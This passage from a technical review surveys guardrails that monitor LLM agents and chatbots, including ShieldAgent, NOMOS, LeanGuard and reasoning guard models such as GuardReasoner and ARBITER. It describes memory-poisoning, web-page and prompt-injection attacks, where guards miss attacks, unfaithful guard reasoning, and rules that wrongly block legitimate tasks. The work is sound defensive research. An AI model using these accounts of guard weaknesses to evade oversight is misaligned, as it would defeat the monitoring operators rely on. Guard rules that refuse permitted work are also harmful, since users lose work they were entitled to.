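Llama Guard 3 let almost everything through, which gives a score of about 50% on a balanced test. It caught 5 of the 162 forbidden hospital requests and 2 of the 100 forbidden web tasks. Xiang and colleagues had not adapted it to the rules, although this can be done by listing them as categories in its prompt. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this in *AGrail*, and its recall rose to 13% on the web test but was zero on the hospital test. The new categories didn't help with the hospital requests because Llama Guard learned to recognise harmful content, and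 a nurse's question about a diagnosis contains none.

AGrail, Luo and colleagues' own guard, is meant for situations where nobody has written down every rule. It starts from three general goals, keeping information accurate, confidential and available, and works out specific checks for each action. It uses two copies of the same language model. The first retrieves the checks stored for similar actions, then revises them, merges duplicates and adds new ones. The second deletes checks that are redundant or would block legitimate work, and carries out the rest by reasoning or by calling a tool. For example, before an agent moves a file, the second copy might call a tool to check whether the move would overwrite an existing file. AGrail then stores the revised checks for next time.

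AGrail did well on the two tests from *GuardAgent*, but so did a plain prompt. On the web test, AGrail was 98.4% accurate with GPT-4o, a newer model than the one Xiang and colleagues used. GPT-4o without AGrail, prompted with one worked example, was 99.0% accurate, well above GuardAgent's 90.0%. GuardAgent's advantage in 2024 may therefore have come partly from the weakness of the models it was compared with.

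AGrail helped more where the rules were vague. Luo and colleagues built a test called Safe-OS, in which an agent operates a computer. GPT-4o, simply prompted to judge the agent's actions, allowed only 52.4% of the harmless ones. AGrail allowed 95.6% and stopped every prompt injection. However, AGrail's checks change as it runs, so an operator can't easily show in advance which ones will apply. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on the web test also varied by about eight percentage points depending on the order of the cases.

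### ShieldAgent: extracting rules from a policy document

GuardAgent's rules fit in a prompt, but many organisations keep theirs in long documents. ShieldAgent, which Chen, Kang and Li released in March 2025 (*SHIELDAGENT*), builds its rules from such documents, including the EU's AI Act and the handbook of the software company GitLab. Kang and Li had earlier created R²-Guard.

GPT-4o first splits the document into separate policies. For each one it records the definitions, the scope, the exact wording and the source, so that a person can trace a rule back to its origin. It then translates each policy into a logical rule made up of statements that are either true or false. One of the GitLab rules is

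(the data is confidential AND the user is NOT authorised) IMPLIES NOT delete the data

Some statements describe actions, such as deleting data, and others describe facts, such as whether the data is confidential. A rule may also link one fact to another, as in GitLab's policy, where private data counts as "red data". The rules use linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". ShieldAgent's rules can therefore express the order of events, which R²-Guard's could not, although the GitLab examples in the paper don't do this.

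The first translation is often too vague to check, so ShieldAgent improves the rules in two alternating stages. In the refinement stage, GPT-4o rewrites rules so that each statement is something the guard can observe in the agent's history, and splits rules that combine several conditions. To save effort, ShieldAgent can start with the vaguest rules. It estimates vagueness by representing each statement's meaning as a list of numbers and measuring how similar the statement is to its closest neighbours, on the assumption that a specific statement resembles few others. Each rule is given the vagueness score of its vaguest statement.

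Refining rules one at a time can create duplicates and contradictions. In the pruning stage, ShieldAgent groups similar statements and GPT-4o merges those that mean the same thing. Refinement and pruning repeat until nothing changes or the budget runs out. A person may then review the result.

Finally, ShieldAgent sorts the rules by action. If an agent is about to delete data, the guard retrieves only the rules relevant to deletion. Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 1,080 rules, so checking all of them at every step would be very slow.

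Much depends on how the policy is translated into logic, and the paper itself contains a faulty translation. Chen and colleagues' prompt to GPT-4o includes an example that translates "only authorised users can access personal data" as "if the user is authorised and has a legitimate need, then access personal data". This obliges authorised users with a legitimate need to access the data and places no limit on anyone else. The correct translation is "if a user accesses personal data, then the user is authorised".

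### ShieldAgent: judging an action

When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for it and checks which of their statements are true. It plans these checks using similar cases from its memory. It can search the agent's history, ask a yes-or-no question of a small model trained for the purpose, or send images, audio and text to a moderation service. After marking every statement true or false, ShieldAgent writes and runs a program that checks each rule and lists the broken ones.

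A broken rule does not automatically block the action, because each rule has a weight, as in R²-Guard's Markov logic network. Chen and colleagues expected that enforcing every rule strictly would cause many false alarms. ShieldAgent then compares two possible worlds in which the facts are the same, one where the agent takes the action and one where it does not. Chen and colleagues call the test the relative safety condition:

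allow the action if P(action | facts) − P(no action | facts) ≥ ε

ShieldAgent calculates these probabilities as R²-Guard does, but from the rule weights alone, without classifier scores. The operator chooses ε, and a higher value makes the guard stricter.

Suppose an unauthorised user asks the agent to delete confidential data, and the GitLab rule above is the only one that applies. The table shows the result for three cases, with ε set to −0.1.

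| Case | P(action) | P(no action) | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised user, rule weight 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.76 | block |
| Unauthorised user, rule weight 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | −0.05 | allow |
| Authorised user, either weight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | allow |

In the first case, the world with the deletion breaks the rule and gets a factor of e⁰ = 1, while the world without the deletion gets e² = 7.39. Dividing each factor by their sum gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. In the second case, the rule is so weak that breaking it stays within the tolerance. For an authorised user, both worlds obey the rule, so they are equally probable.

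Chen and colleagues compare two worlds because the probability of a single world is unstable, and a fixed threshold on it could cause many false alarms. Anything the two worlds share cancels out in the comparison. The facts are fixed by this stage, so both worlds contain the same facts, including any mistaken ones. Rules that link only facts, such as the one about red data, therefore cannot change the verdict when ε is zero. Chen and colleagues argue that these rules protect the guard when it gets a fact wrong, but the accuracy of the verdict still depends on the facts that ShieldAgent collected.

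The formula also limits the choice of ε. An agent that does nothing cannot break a prohibition, so if all the rules for an action are prohibitions, the difference is never above zero and a positive ε would always block the action.

ShieldAgent learns the weights from actions labelled safe or unsafe, or from simulated data like R²-Guard's. Training changes the weights only when they make the wrong world more probable, for example when a safe action comes out less probable than inaction.

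### How well ShieldAgent works

Chen and colleagues built their main test, ShieldAgent-Bench, themselves. It contains 3,110 trajectories from a web agent working in six environments, including a shopping site, GitLab and a customer database. Half are safe. Chen and colleagues produced the unsafe half by attacking the agent, either planting misleading examples in its memory or altering the web pages it visited. People then reviewed every label. In the table, the first figure in each cell covers attacks on the agent's memory, and the second covers attacks through web pages.

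| Guard | Accuracy | False positive rate | Broken rules identified | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one prompt with the whole policy | 73.3% / 75.8% | 7.6% / 6.6% | 31.5% / 31.5% | 6.3 / 6.7 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt per rule | 82.0% / 81.6% | 18.1% / 15.0% | 69.0% / 75.0% | 75.3 / 80.1 |
| GuardAgent | 81.4% / 84.8% | 14.3% / 10.7% | 55.9% / 70.0% | 62.3 / 58.7 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% / 91.7% | 5.6% / 4.0% | 87.5% / 92.7% | 31.1 / 33.8 |

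ShieldAgent leads the next best guard by 8.4 percentage points on memory attacks and 6.9 on web page attacks. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues report an 11.3% lead, which matches the relative improvement over using one prompt per rule.

Using one prompt per rule causes many false alarms because a single mistaken alarm flags the whole trajectory. With 27 rules, a false alarm rate of 0.7% per rule would flag about 17% of harmless trajectories if the errors were independent. ShieldAgent checks fewer rules and weighs the broken ones against each other, which plausibly explains its lower false alarm rate.

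If safe and unsafe trajectories are equally common for both kinds of attack, then by these figures ShieldAgent caught about 87% of the unsafe ones, compared with 54% to 58% for the single prompt. In ordinary use, where few trajectories are unsafe, a false positive rate of 5.6% would still make most alarms false. ShieldAgent also takes about five times as long as the single prompt. The 58.2% cut in inference time that Chen and colleagues claim is relative to using one prompt per rule.

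The test favours ShieldAgent in one important way. Chen and colleagues designed each attack to make the agent break a rule they had already extracted from the policies, and they gave every guard the same policy. The scores therefore measure how well ShieldAgent applies its rules, but not how often extraction misses a rule or gets it wrong.

ShieldAgent also led on three tests by other teams, with accuracies of 91.1%, 94.1% and 86.9%, against 84.0%, 90.3% and 78.4% for the next best guard in the main comparison. These tests supplied only the instructions, so Chen and colleagues had to add the policies and trajectories. They write in the caption to the detailed results for one test, AgentHarm, that they "slightly perturbed" the numbers by 0.1, but they do not explain why. Those published figures therefore differ from the measured ones, though not by enough to affect the ranking.

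In a live test, the guards checked each step a web agent took and gave it feedback so it could correct itself. Chen and colleagues measured the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with policy. Averaged over the six environments, compliance was 45% without a guard, 54% with GuardAgent and 63% with ShieldAgent. The largest gain was on GitLab, from 22.8% to 50.7%. Even with ShieldAgent, more than a third of the completed tasks broke a policy on average, which is much worse than its accuracy on recorded trajectories would suggest. The measure leaves out unfinished tasks, so it cannot show whether the guard stopped the agent from completing its work.

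### What goes wrong when a model extracts the rules

More than a year later, *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often extracted rules are faulty. Like ShieldAgent, NOMOS uses a language model to turn a policy document into rules. Ordinary program code then applies the rules to each tool call, whereas PolicyGuard has a model check every call that would change something.

Yu and colleagues used policies from τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the shop (13%). One of the shop's policies requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. Because this included the two tools that perform authentication,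 no conversation could have got past that point. Other rules required the customer's approval just to look up a flight, or depended on information that the tool never receives.

A language model acting as the guard might notice that such a rule makes no sense, but program code enforces it as written. NOMOS therefore checks each rule against the list of available tools and the inputs each tool accepts, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It also merged duplicates and dropped rules that appeared in too few of five extraction runs. After these steps, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop. A stronger model made some of the same mistakes, so better extraction alone does not remove the need for these checks.

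The checks do not catch a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. The telecoms policy requires the agent to make sure that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The extracted rule reversed this policy, like the faulty translation in ShieldAgent's prompt, and forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying conversations that an unguarded agent had completed successfully. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them.

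With the corrected rules, the share of record-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of when the agent needs the customer's confirmation, and it is 36.8% on a looser reading. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Each decision took microseconds, compared with half a minute for ShieldAgent.

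The rules interfered more with ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. On banking tasks, they reduced the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to zero, but they also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack from 79.2% to 70.8%. On tasks in the messaging service Slack, one automatic repair of a rule stopped the remaining successful attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. The repaired rule let the agent write only to recipients the user had named, but in many legitimate tasks the agent finds the recipients by reading.

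### How much of a policy can code enforce?

NOMOS is a symbolic guardrail, the term Hong, She and colleagues (2026) use in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* for program code that enforces fixed rules without relying on a model's judgment. They argue that GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent can make violations rarer but never rule them out, because in each a language model writes or applies the checks while the agent is running. Code that checks whether a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it gives the same answer however persuasive the customer is.

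In work first released in April 2026, Hong and colleagues went through three policies sentence by sentence to see which requirements code could enforce. One was the airline policy from τ²-bench, and another came from CAR-bench, a test of voice assistants in cars. Language models wrote the third for MedAgentBench, a test of agents that handle medical records, because it had no safety policy.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
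|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Without the model-written medical policy, the total would be 86%. Both figures are for policies from research tests, not from companies, and for agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools.

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple measures. The most common is to check a tool call's details against a database before running it, for instance to confirm that a customer has not already taken the flight they want to cancel. Others are a fixed confirmation screen and a standard message in place of one the model writes. The other five requirements need the guard to track the order of events or where information came from.

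The requirements that code could not enforce fall into four groups:

- **Tone and manner**, such as a medical assistant staying neutral.
- **Accuracy**, such as giving no information that did not come from the user or a tool.
- **Procedure**, such as asking for the customer's details before discussing the trip.
- **Common sense**, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

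A developer can sometimes change a requirement so that it no longer falls into these groups. For example, code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but the rule would turn away a customer who asks to be paid back for a ruined holiday. Hong and colleagues suggest using code wherever possible and model-based guards for the rest. But *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of models and guards that apply written policies, found them far from reliable when one rule depends on another.

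Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the coded rules. Without them, GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable airline rule in 52% of tasks and the stronger GPT-5 did so in 20%, although both had the full policy in their prompts. When simulated users tried to make GPT-5 break the medical rules, it broke them in 62% to 78% of tasks, depending on which tools it had. With the coded rules, the rate was zero by design, because the code rejects any tool call that breaks one.

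The agents remained at least as useful. In the car test, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed rose from 59% to 72%. In the airline test, it rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, but with only 50 tasks, neither gain was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps because it shows the agent why the call failed and prompts it to try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result.

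### What a proof adds

A guarantee of this kind holds only if the code does what its author intended. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, went a step further and proved that their checking program applies its rules correctly. They wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a tool call only under these conditions:

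allow = (at least one permission applies) AND (every requirement holds) AND (no prohibition applies) AND (no check fails with an error)

Under the last condition, missing information leads to a refusal. Requirements can also cover earlier steps, such as the agent looking up an order before changing it. Text returned by a tool never counts as evidence, so an injected note saying that the customer has already agreed has no effect.

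The proof shows only that the program matches the rules in Lean. A language model helped translate those rules from the original policy, and people corrected the translation by hand, so the rules could still differ from the policy. The program also needs accurate facts about the customer and the booking.

On τ²-bench, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record, while LeanGuard let none through. Task success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without a guard. This supports Hong and colleagues' explanation of why error messages help.

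Much stricter rules reduced useful work much more. On DTap, a collection of simulated attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. This cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, LeanGuard stopped most attacks with no loss of useful work. The amount of useful work lost to fixed rules therefore depends largely on whether they allow the actions that ordinary tasks need.

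Checks on tool calls don't catch harm in the agent's written answers. In customer service and travel, attacks carried out only through the answer still succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it.

Fixed rules are also hard to write for tools that can do almost anything. LeanGuard cannot predict the effect of a general shell command, so it blocks all such commands. That is acceptable for an airline's customer service agent, but it would make a coding agent useless. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 safety tests for general-purpose agents and found none that gave the agent a general set of rules precise enough for code to enforce.

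## 2025 to 2026: Training a guard model to reason before its verdict

A model has to judge the cases for which nobody can write a rule precise enough for code to enforce. From early 2025, several teams tried to improve that judgment by training guard models to write out intermediate steps before the verdict. Language models had made large gains in mathematics and programming this way, and the teams hoped for the same in safety. Most of these guards judge chatbot prompts and responses rather than agents' actions.

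### GuardReasoner: learning from written reasoning

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for this work. Its guard model determines three things at once: whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

Liu and colleagues started from four public data sets that had labels but no explanations. For each example, they gave GPT-4o the prompt, the response and the correct labels, and asked it to write the reasoning steps leading to those labels. This produced 127,544 examples with about 460,000 steps. They then fine-tuned three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to write the steps before the verdicts.

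A second stage of training concentrates on hard cases. The fine-tuned guard answers each training example several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the example drops out. If they are mixed, Liu and colleagues pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, reasoning included, and train the guard to prefer the correct one. This is a form of direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each pair has a weight:

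weight = 1 + Norm(number of wrong answers − number of right answers)

Norm scales the difference to between −0.2 and 0.2, giving more weight to examples the guard usually gets wrong. To find more hard cases, Liu and colleagues also collected answers from three guards trained on different parts of the data. The largest model's second stage used about 15,000 pairs.

The table shows F1 on each task, averaged over 13 test sets in all.

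| | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.685 | 0.650 | 0.563 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.834 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 0.727 | 0.770 | 0.901 | 0.799 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.899 | 0.820 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.900 | 0.841 |

The lead of 0.208 over Llama Guard 3 overstates the benefit of reasoning, because just over half of that lead comes from detecting refusals, a task Llama Guard never learned. WildGuard, which handles all three tasks without reasoning first, trails by only 0.021.

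The general models were also at a disadvantage because they often declined to judge a text (GPT-4o in 37% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 46%), and Liu and colleagues counted each of these cases as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal". The lead over GPT-4o is 5.74 points out of 100 in the abstract, but 5.47 when calculated from the scores in the results table.

Several of the test sets come from the same collections as the training data. On other test sets, the results are mixed. Llama Guard 3 did better on OpenAI's moderation set (0.797 to 0.720) and HarmBench's harmful prompts (0.989 to 0.919), while GuardReasoner did better on XSTest's responses (0.943 to 0.877). GuardReasoner also beat R²-Guard's published AUPRC on XSTest (0.941 to 0.882).

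### Did the reasoning produce the gain?

To find out what reasoning contributed, Liu and colleagues trained the same models on the same data sets without the written steps. The 8B version averaged 0.675. Adding the steps raised this to 0.833, and the second stage added another 0.007.

But the guard without reasoning was suspiciously weak. It scored 0.789 when trained on WildGuard's data alone, so adding the three other data sets had made it much worse, mainly at detecting refusals. Reasoning might have improved a better-trained guard far less.

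Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested this with GuardReasoner's training data. Na trained one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning plus verdicts and another, with the same settings, on verdicts alone. The first averaged 0.8135 and the second 0.8142. Liu and colleagues' guard without reasoning had reached only 0.747 at that size, so its low score probably came from the way they trained it. Na also trained a 395-million-parameter model that reads the text once and outputs only labels. It scored 0.829, slightly higher than the released 1B and 3B versions of GuardReasoner.

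Na's controlled comparison covers only small models, and an 8B model may make better use of its reasoning steps. Each test example also involves just one judgment about a short text. Na expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several steps or combines several rules.

### Fewer examples and shorter reasoning

A year earlier, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien at NVIDIA had found that reasoning helped a larger model slightly (*Safety Through Reasoning*, 2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data with and without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, generated the reasoning and was also given the correct labels. Its drafts often repeated themselves or mentioned the labels, so the researchers filtered them and had the bad ones rewritten.

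The table shows average F1 on standard safety tests and on custom policies, which are rules the guard first sees when it has to apply them.

| Guard | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning, all examples | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Full reasoning, 500 examples | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| One-sentence reasoning, all examples | 0.841 | 0.854 |
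| Two-mode guard, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Two-mode guard, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

Reasoning added 0.009 on standard tests and 0.033 on custom policies, which fits Na's expectation.

Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning guards need far fewer training examples than other guards. Their 5,000 examples are about 6% of the size of WildGuard's training set, which has about 87,000. The result for 500 examples required 50 passes through the data. With the usual number of passes, guards trained on 500 examples averaged only 0.746 on the standard tests. The main results also include no guard trained on the same 5,000 examples without reasoning. Na's label-only model also needed little data, and its score fell by less than 0.02 when it was trained on a quarter of the examples.

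Sreedhar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 shorten its reasoning from an average of 15 sentences to fixed lengths, and trained a separate guard on each version. On standard tests, the guard trained on one-sentence reasoning did as well as the one trained on the full reasoning, but it scored 0.024 lower on custom policies. A guard without reasoning took 0.019 seconds per example. Full reasoning increased that time by 171%, and one-sentence reasoning by 35%.

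Half of the two-mode guard's training examples included reasoning and half did not, and a word at the start of the prompt set the mode. With reasoning off, it still beat the guard trained without any reasoning. On familiar categories, an 8B guard therefore seems to benefit from training on reasoning even when it doesn't write any during use.

Sreedhar and colleagues also looked for hard examples by having a guard answer each one four times. It was right all four times on 85% of them. Repeating the examples it got right only some of the time in a further round of training raised F1 on standard tests from 0.841 to 0.848.

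NVIDIA used much the same method for its *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, released in November 2025. The company trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on one-sentence reasoning condensed from the output of another model, Qwen3-32B. Developers can turn the reasoning on or off with an instruction at the end of the prompt. NVIDIA recommends leaving it off for standard categories and turning it on for complex or new policies.

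In the 2025 study, one-sentence reasoning did worst on new policies. When Sreedhar and colleagues added training conversations in which a chatbot must keep to permitted topics, their one-sentence guard's score on custom policies rose from 0.854 to 0.876, about level with full reasoning. Nemotron's training data also include such conversations, but NVIDIA warns that performance may drop on very specific policies and advises against relying on the model alone to make decisions.

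### RSafe: rewarding correct verdicts

GuardReasoner and NVIDIA's guards learn to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and about 10,000 public examples. The prompt lists the safety categories and tells the guard to reason step by step before it answers "safe" or "unsafe". Each answer earns

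reward = α × format + (1 − α) × accuracy

Format is 1 if the answer has the required layout, with marked-off reasoning followed by a verdict, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is 1 if the layout is correct and the verdict matches the label. The reward does not directly measure the quality of the reasoning.

The guard answers each example several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose α is 0.2 and the guard gives four answers. Two are correct and earn 1, one has the right layout but the wrong verdict and earns 0.2, and one has the wrong layout and earns 0. The average is 0.55, so training makes the two correct answers more probable and the other two less probable. A penalty keeps the guard from changing too much from the original model.

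On six test sets from the same sources as its training data, RSafe's F1 averaged 0.82. GuardReasoner 8B matched that average after training on more than ten times as many examples. A version of RSafe without the reasoning step averaged 0.71. That gap is much larger than Na or Sreedhar and colleagues found. Part of it may come from the training method, since a guard that outputs only a verdict gives reinforcement learning few different outputs to compare. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 labels would have been more informative.

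For unfamiliar data, Zheng and colleagues used WildGuard's test set, which includes both plain prompts and adversarial ones written to get past a guard.

| F1 on WildGuard's test set | All prompts | Adversarial | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 0.772 | 0.609 | 0.872 |
| RSafe | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.845 |
| RSafe, given the test set's categories | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.899 |

RSafe tied with Llama Guard overall, doing better on adversarial prompts and worse on plain ones. It beat Llama Guard on both after Zheng and colleagues added the test set's own categories to RSafe's prompt. They did not do the same for Llama Guard, which can also read categories from its prompt.

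Sreedhar and colleagues applied the same learning algorithm to hard examples after fine-tuning a model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the model's overall score fell. Reinforcement learning may work better as a substitute for training on a teacher's reasoning than as an addition to it, though two experiments with different models and data are not enough to establish that.

### ARBITER: arguing both sides

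GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 knew the correct label before they wrote their reasoning, so they were justifying a decision already made. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, argue that a guard trained on such text does not learn to consider the other side. Their guard, ARBITER, judges a prompt in five steps:

1. It writes the strongest plausible case that the prompt is safe.
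2. It writes the strongest plausible case that the prompt is unsafe.
3. It compares the two in a short deliberation.
4. It names the winner, "safe" or "unsafe".
5. It gives the final label and, if the label is "unsafe", copies out the words or phrases that make the prompt unsafe.

The reasoning is brief, with a limit of 24 tokens (words or parts of words) for each case and 40 for the deliberation.

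In ARBITER, Llama 3.1 8B writes the two cases and the deliberation for each training prompt, without a teacher model and without seeing the label. Islam and colleagues then add the correct winner, label and phrases, and fine-tune the same model on the result. If the deliberation favoured the wrong case, the example still ends with the correct winner, which could teach the guard to ignore its deliberation. Another part of the training counters this by pushing the model's internal representation of the deliberation towards that of the correct case.

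Islam and colleagues also changed how training counts errors. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over all tokens, so a label of one or two tokens hardly counts beside some 90 tokens of reasoning. For ARBITER, they average the error within each part of the output and then add up the parts:

loss = 0.1 × reasoning + 0.5 × winner + 1 × label + 1 × phrases + 0.1 × formatting + 0.2 × alignment

The alignment term pulls the deliberation towards the correct case. The exact weights matter little, since every other setting Islam and colleagues tried gave an F1 within 0.01 of this one.

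Islam and colleagues trained three versions of ARBITER, each on one data set. On test prompts from the data set each version was trained on, ARBITER scored 0.872 for Aegis 2.0, 0.891 for WildGuard and 0.823 for ToxicChat. GuardReasoner 8B, a single model trained on data from all three data sets, scored 0.831, 0.890 and 0.748. When each version was tested on the other two data sets, ARBITER beat the other guards trained on the same data in five of six comparisons.

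They also trained versions with different kinds of reasoning and different ways of counting errors. The table shows each version's F1 score, averaged over the three data sets.

| Reasoning | How training counts errors | Same data set | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all tokens together | 0.844 | 0.753 |
| Ordinary | all tokens together | 0.745 | 0.673 |
| Both sides | all tokens together | 0.776 | 0.713 |
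| Ordinary | part by part | 0.864 | 0.751 |
| Both sides (ARBITER) | part by part | 0.860 | 0.768 |

With the usual way of counting errors, both kinds of reasoning made the guard worse. Counting errors part by part reversed this and made a bigger difference than arguing both sides. On other data sets, ARBITER's lead over the guard without reasoning was 0.015, mostly from the version trained on ToxicChat and tested on Aegis 2.0. Islam and colleagues did not try the new way of counting on a guard without reasoning, so some of the remaining gain may not come from reasoning.

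False alarms varied widely between data sets. The version trained on WildGuard wrongly flagged 6% of WildGuard's safe prompts and 5% of XSTest's, but 38% of those in Aegis 2.0. The data sets probably use different definitions of unsafe, and a guard trained on one definition will misjudge prompts labelled under another. ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a guard without reasoning.

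### Does the reasoning decide the verdict?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. A guard can write a plausible explanation that played no part in its verdict, and an operator who uses it to trace a mistake will be misled about its cause.

People can find an explanation convincing even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its verdict. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to recheck only cases that GuardReasoner had got wrong according to the original labels, and showed them its predictions and explanations. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner 8B's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 0.811 to 0.899, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 0.685 to 0.694. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the corrections may also partly reflect how persuasive GuardReasoner's explanations were.

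Na looked for signs that GuardReasoner settles on its verdict before writing its reasoning. When Na had the guard write new reasoning for the same inputs, its verdict changed on only about 5% of them. Na also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the verdict from the model's internal activity at the end of the reasoning. When Na applied the probe near the start instead, its confidence that a harmful input was harmful was the same, at 0.67.

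Other work supports this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that, in a guard for text and images, new reasoning changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and longer reasoning was no more likely to be correct. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a probe can sometimes predict a general-purpose model's final answer before the model has written any reasoning.

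These tests do not prove that the reasoning has no effect. Two different arguments can both lead to the right verdict, especially in easy cases. A probe shows that the likely verdict is present early, but not whether it would change if the reasoning pointed the other way. Researchers have tested general-purpose models more directly by planting a mistake in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Still, Na also found that removing the reasoning left accuracy unchanged, so small guards probably reach a verdict in most ordinary cases when they first read the input.

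A guard's verdict sometimes contradicts its reasoning. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe guards that identify a harmful request in their reasoning but then call it safe, and guards that find nothing wrong but then call it unsafe. To reduce such conflicts, the researchers had a model score each training example on whether the reasoning applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it, and kept only the high-scoring ones. They then trained the guard to keep its internal activity while reasoning and while deciding close to the pattern seen in consistent examples.

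Both kinds of conflict became rarer. Accuracy changed little. The 7B guard's F1 on harmful prompts was 0.816, compared with 0.808 for GuardReasoner 8B in the same tests. Consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a guard that decides first and then writes a matching justification is still consistent.

ARBITER's reasoning and verdicts sometimes conflict too. Two people checked 200 of its outputs on Aegis 2.0 and found that the named winner matched the final label in 99.5% of them, but the deliberation supported that winner in only about 85%. The deliberation's conclusion was correct about 80% of the time, whereas on the full test set the final label was correct for about 86% of both safe and unsafe prompts. The verdict therefore seems to draw on something besides the deliberation, which seems to make it more accurate.

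Islam and colleagues rely on the phrases that ARBITER copies from the prompt for a faithful explanation. To test these phrases, they deleted them from prompts that the guard had correctly flagged and ran the guard again. Deleting all the phrases lowered the average probability of "unsafe" from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. The drop was largest for the version trained and tested on Aegis 2.0, where deleting the first phrase alone lowered the probability to 0.54.

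The verdict depends on the phrases the guard names, which an operator can check against the prompt. But deleting the harmful part of a request makes it less harmful, so any competent guard's score should fall, whether or not that guard had named the phrases. Islam and colleagues did not compare these deletions with deleting other words of similar length, or phrases chosen by a different guard. In the version trained and tested on WildGuard, the probability was still 0.56 after every named phrase was deleted, so the guard was also responding to something it had not named.

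Choosing the phrases does not depend on written reasoning either. ARBITER's choices had an average F1 of 0.707 against the phrases marked in the data sets, compared with 0.689 for the version without reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that learns from ARBITER but keeps its reasoning in internal activity instead of text. That guard identified the phrases better than ARBITER in six of nine tests.

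## 2025 to 2026: How guard models are tested against jailbreaks

Most of the scores in the previous section come from fixed sets of labelled prompts, so they are a weaker guide to how a guard performs when someone tries to get past it. Evaluators have five main ways to test this. They can replay known attack prompts, use attacks made for a different model, attack the guard itself, pay people to break it, or write new prompts that no developer could have trained on.

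All five measure only recall, so a result means little unless the evaluator also reports how many harmless requests the guard blocks. In their survey of jailbreak guardrails, Wang and colleagues propose scoring guards on security, efficiency and usefulness together.

### Replaying known attacks

Replaying old attacks takes little effort and tests every guard on the same prompts. A guard with a high score can recognise those attacks and perhaps close variants, but it may still be unable to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Its training data may also have included some of the prompts.

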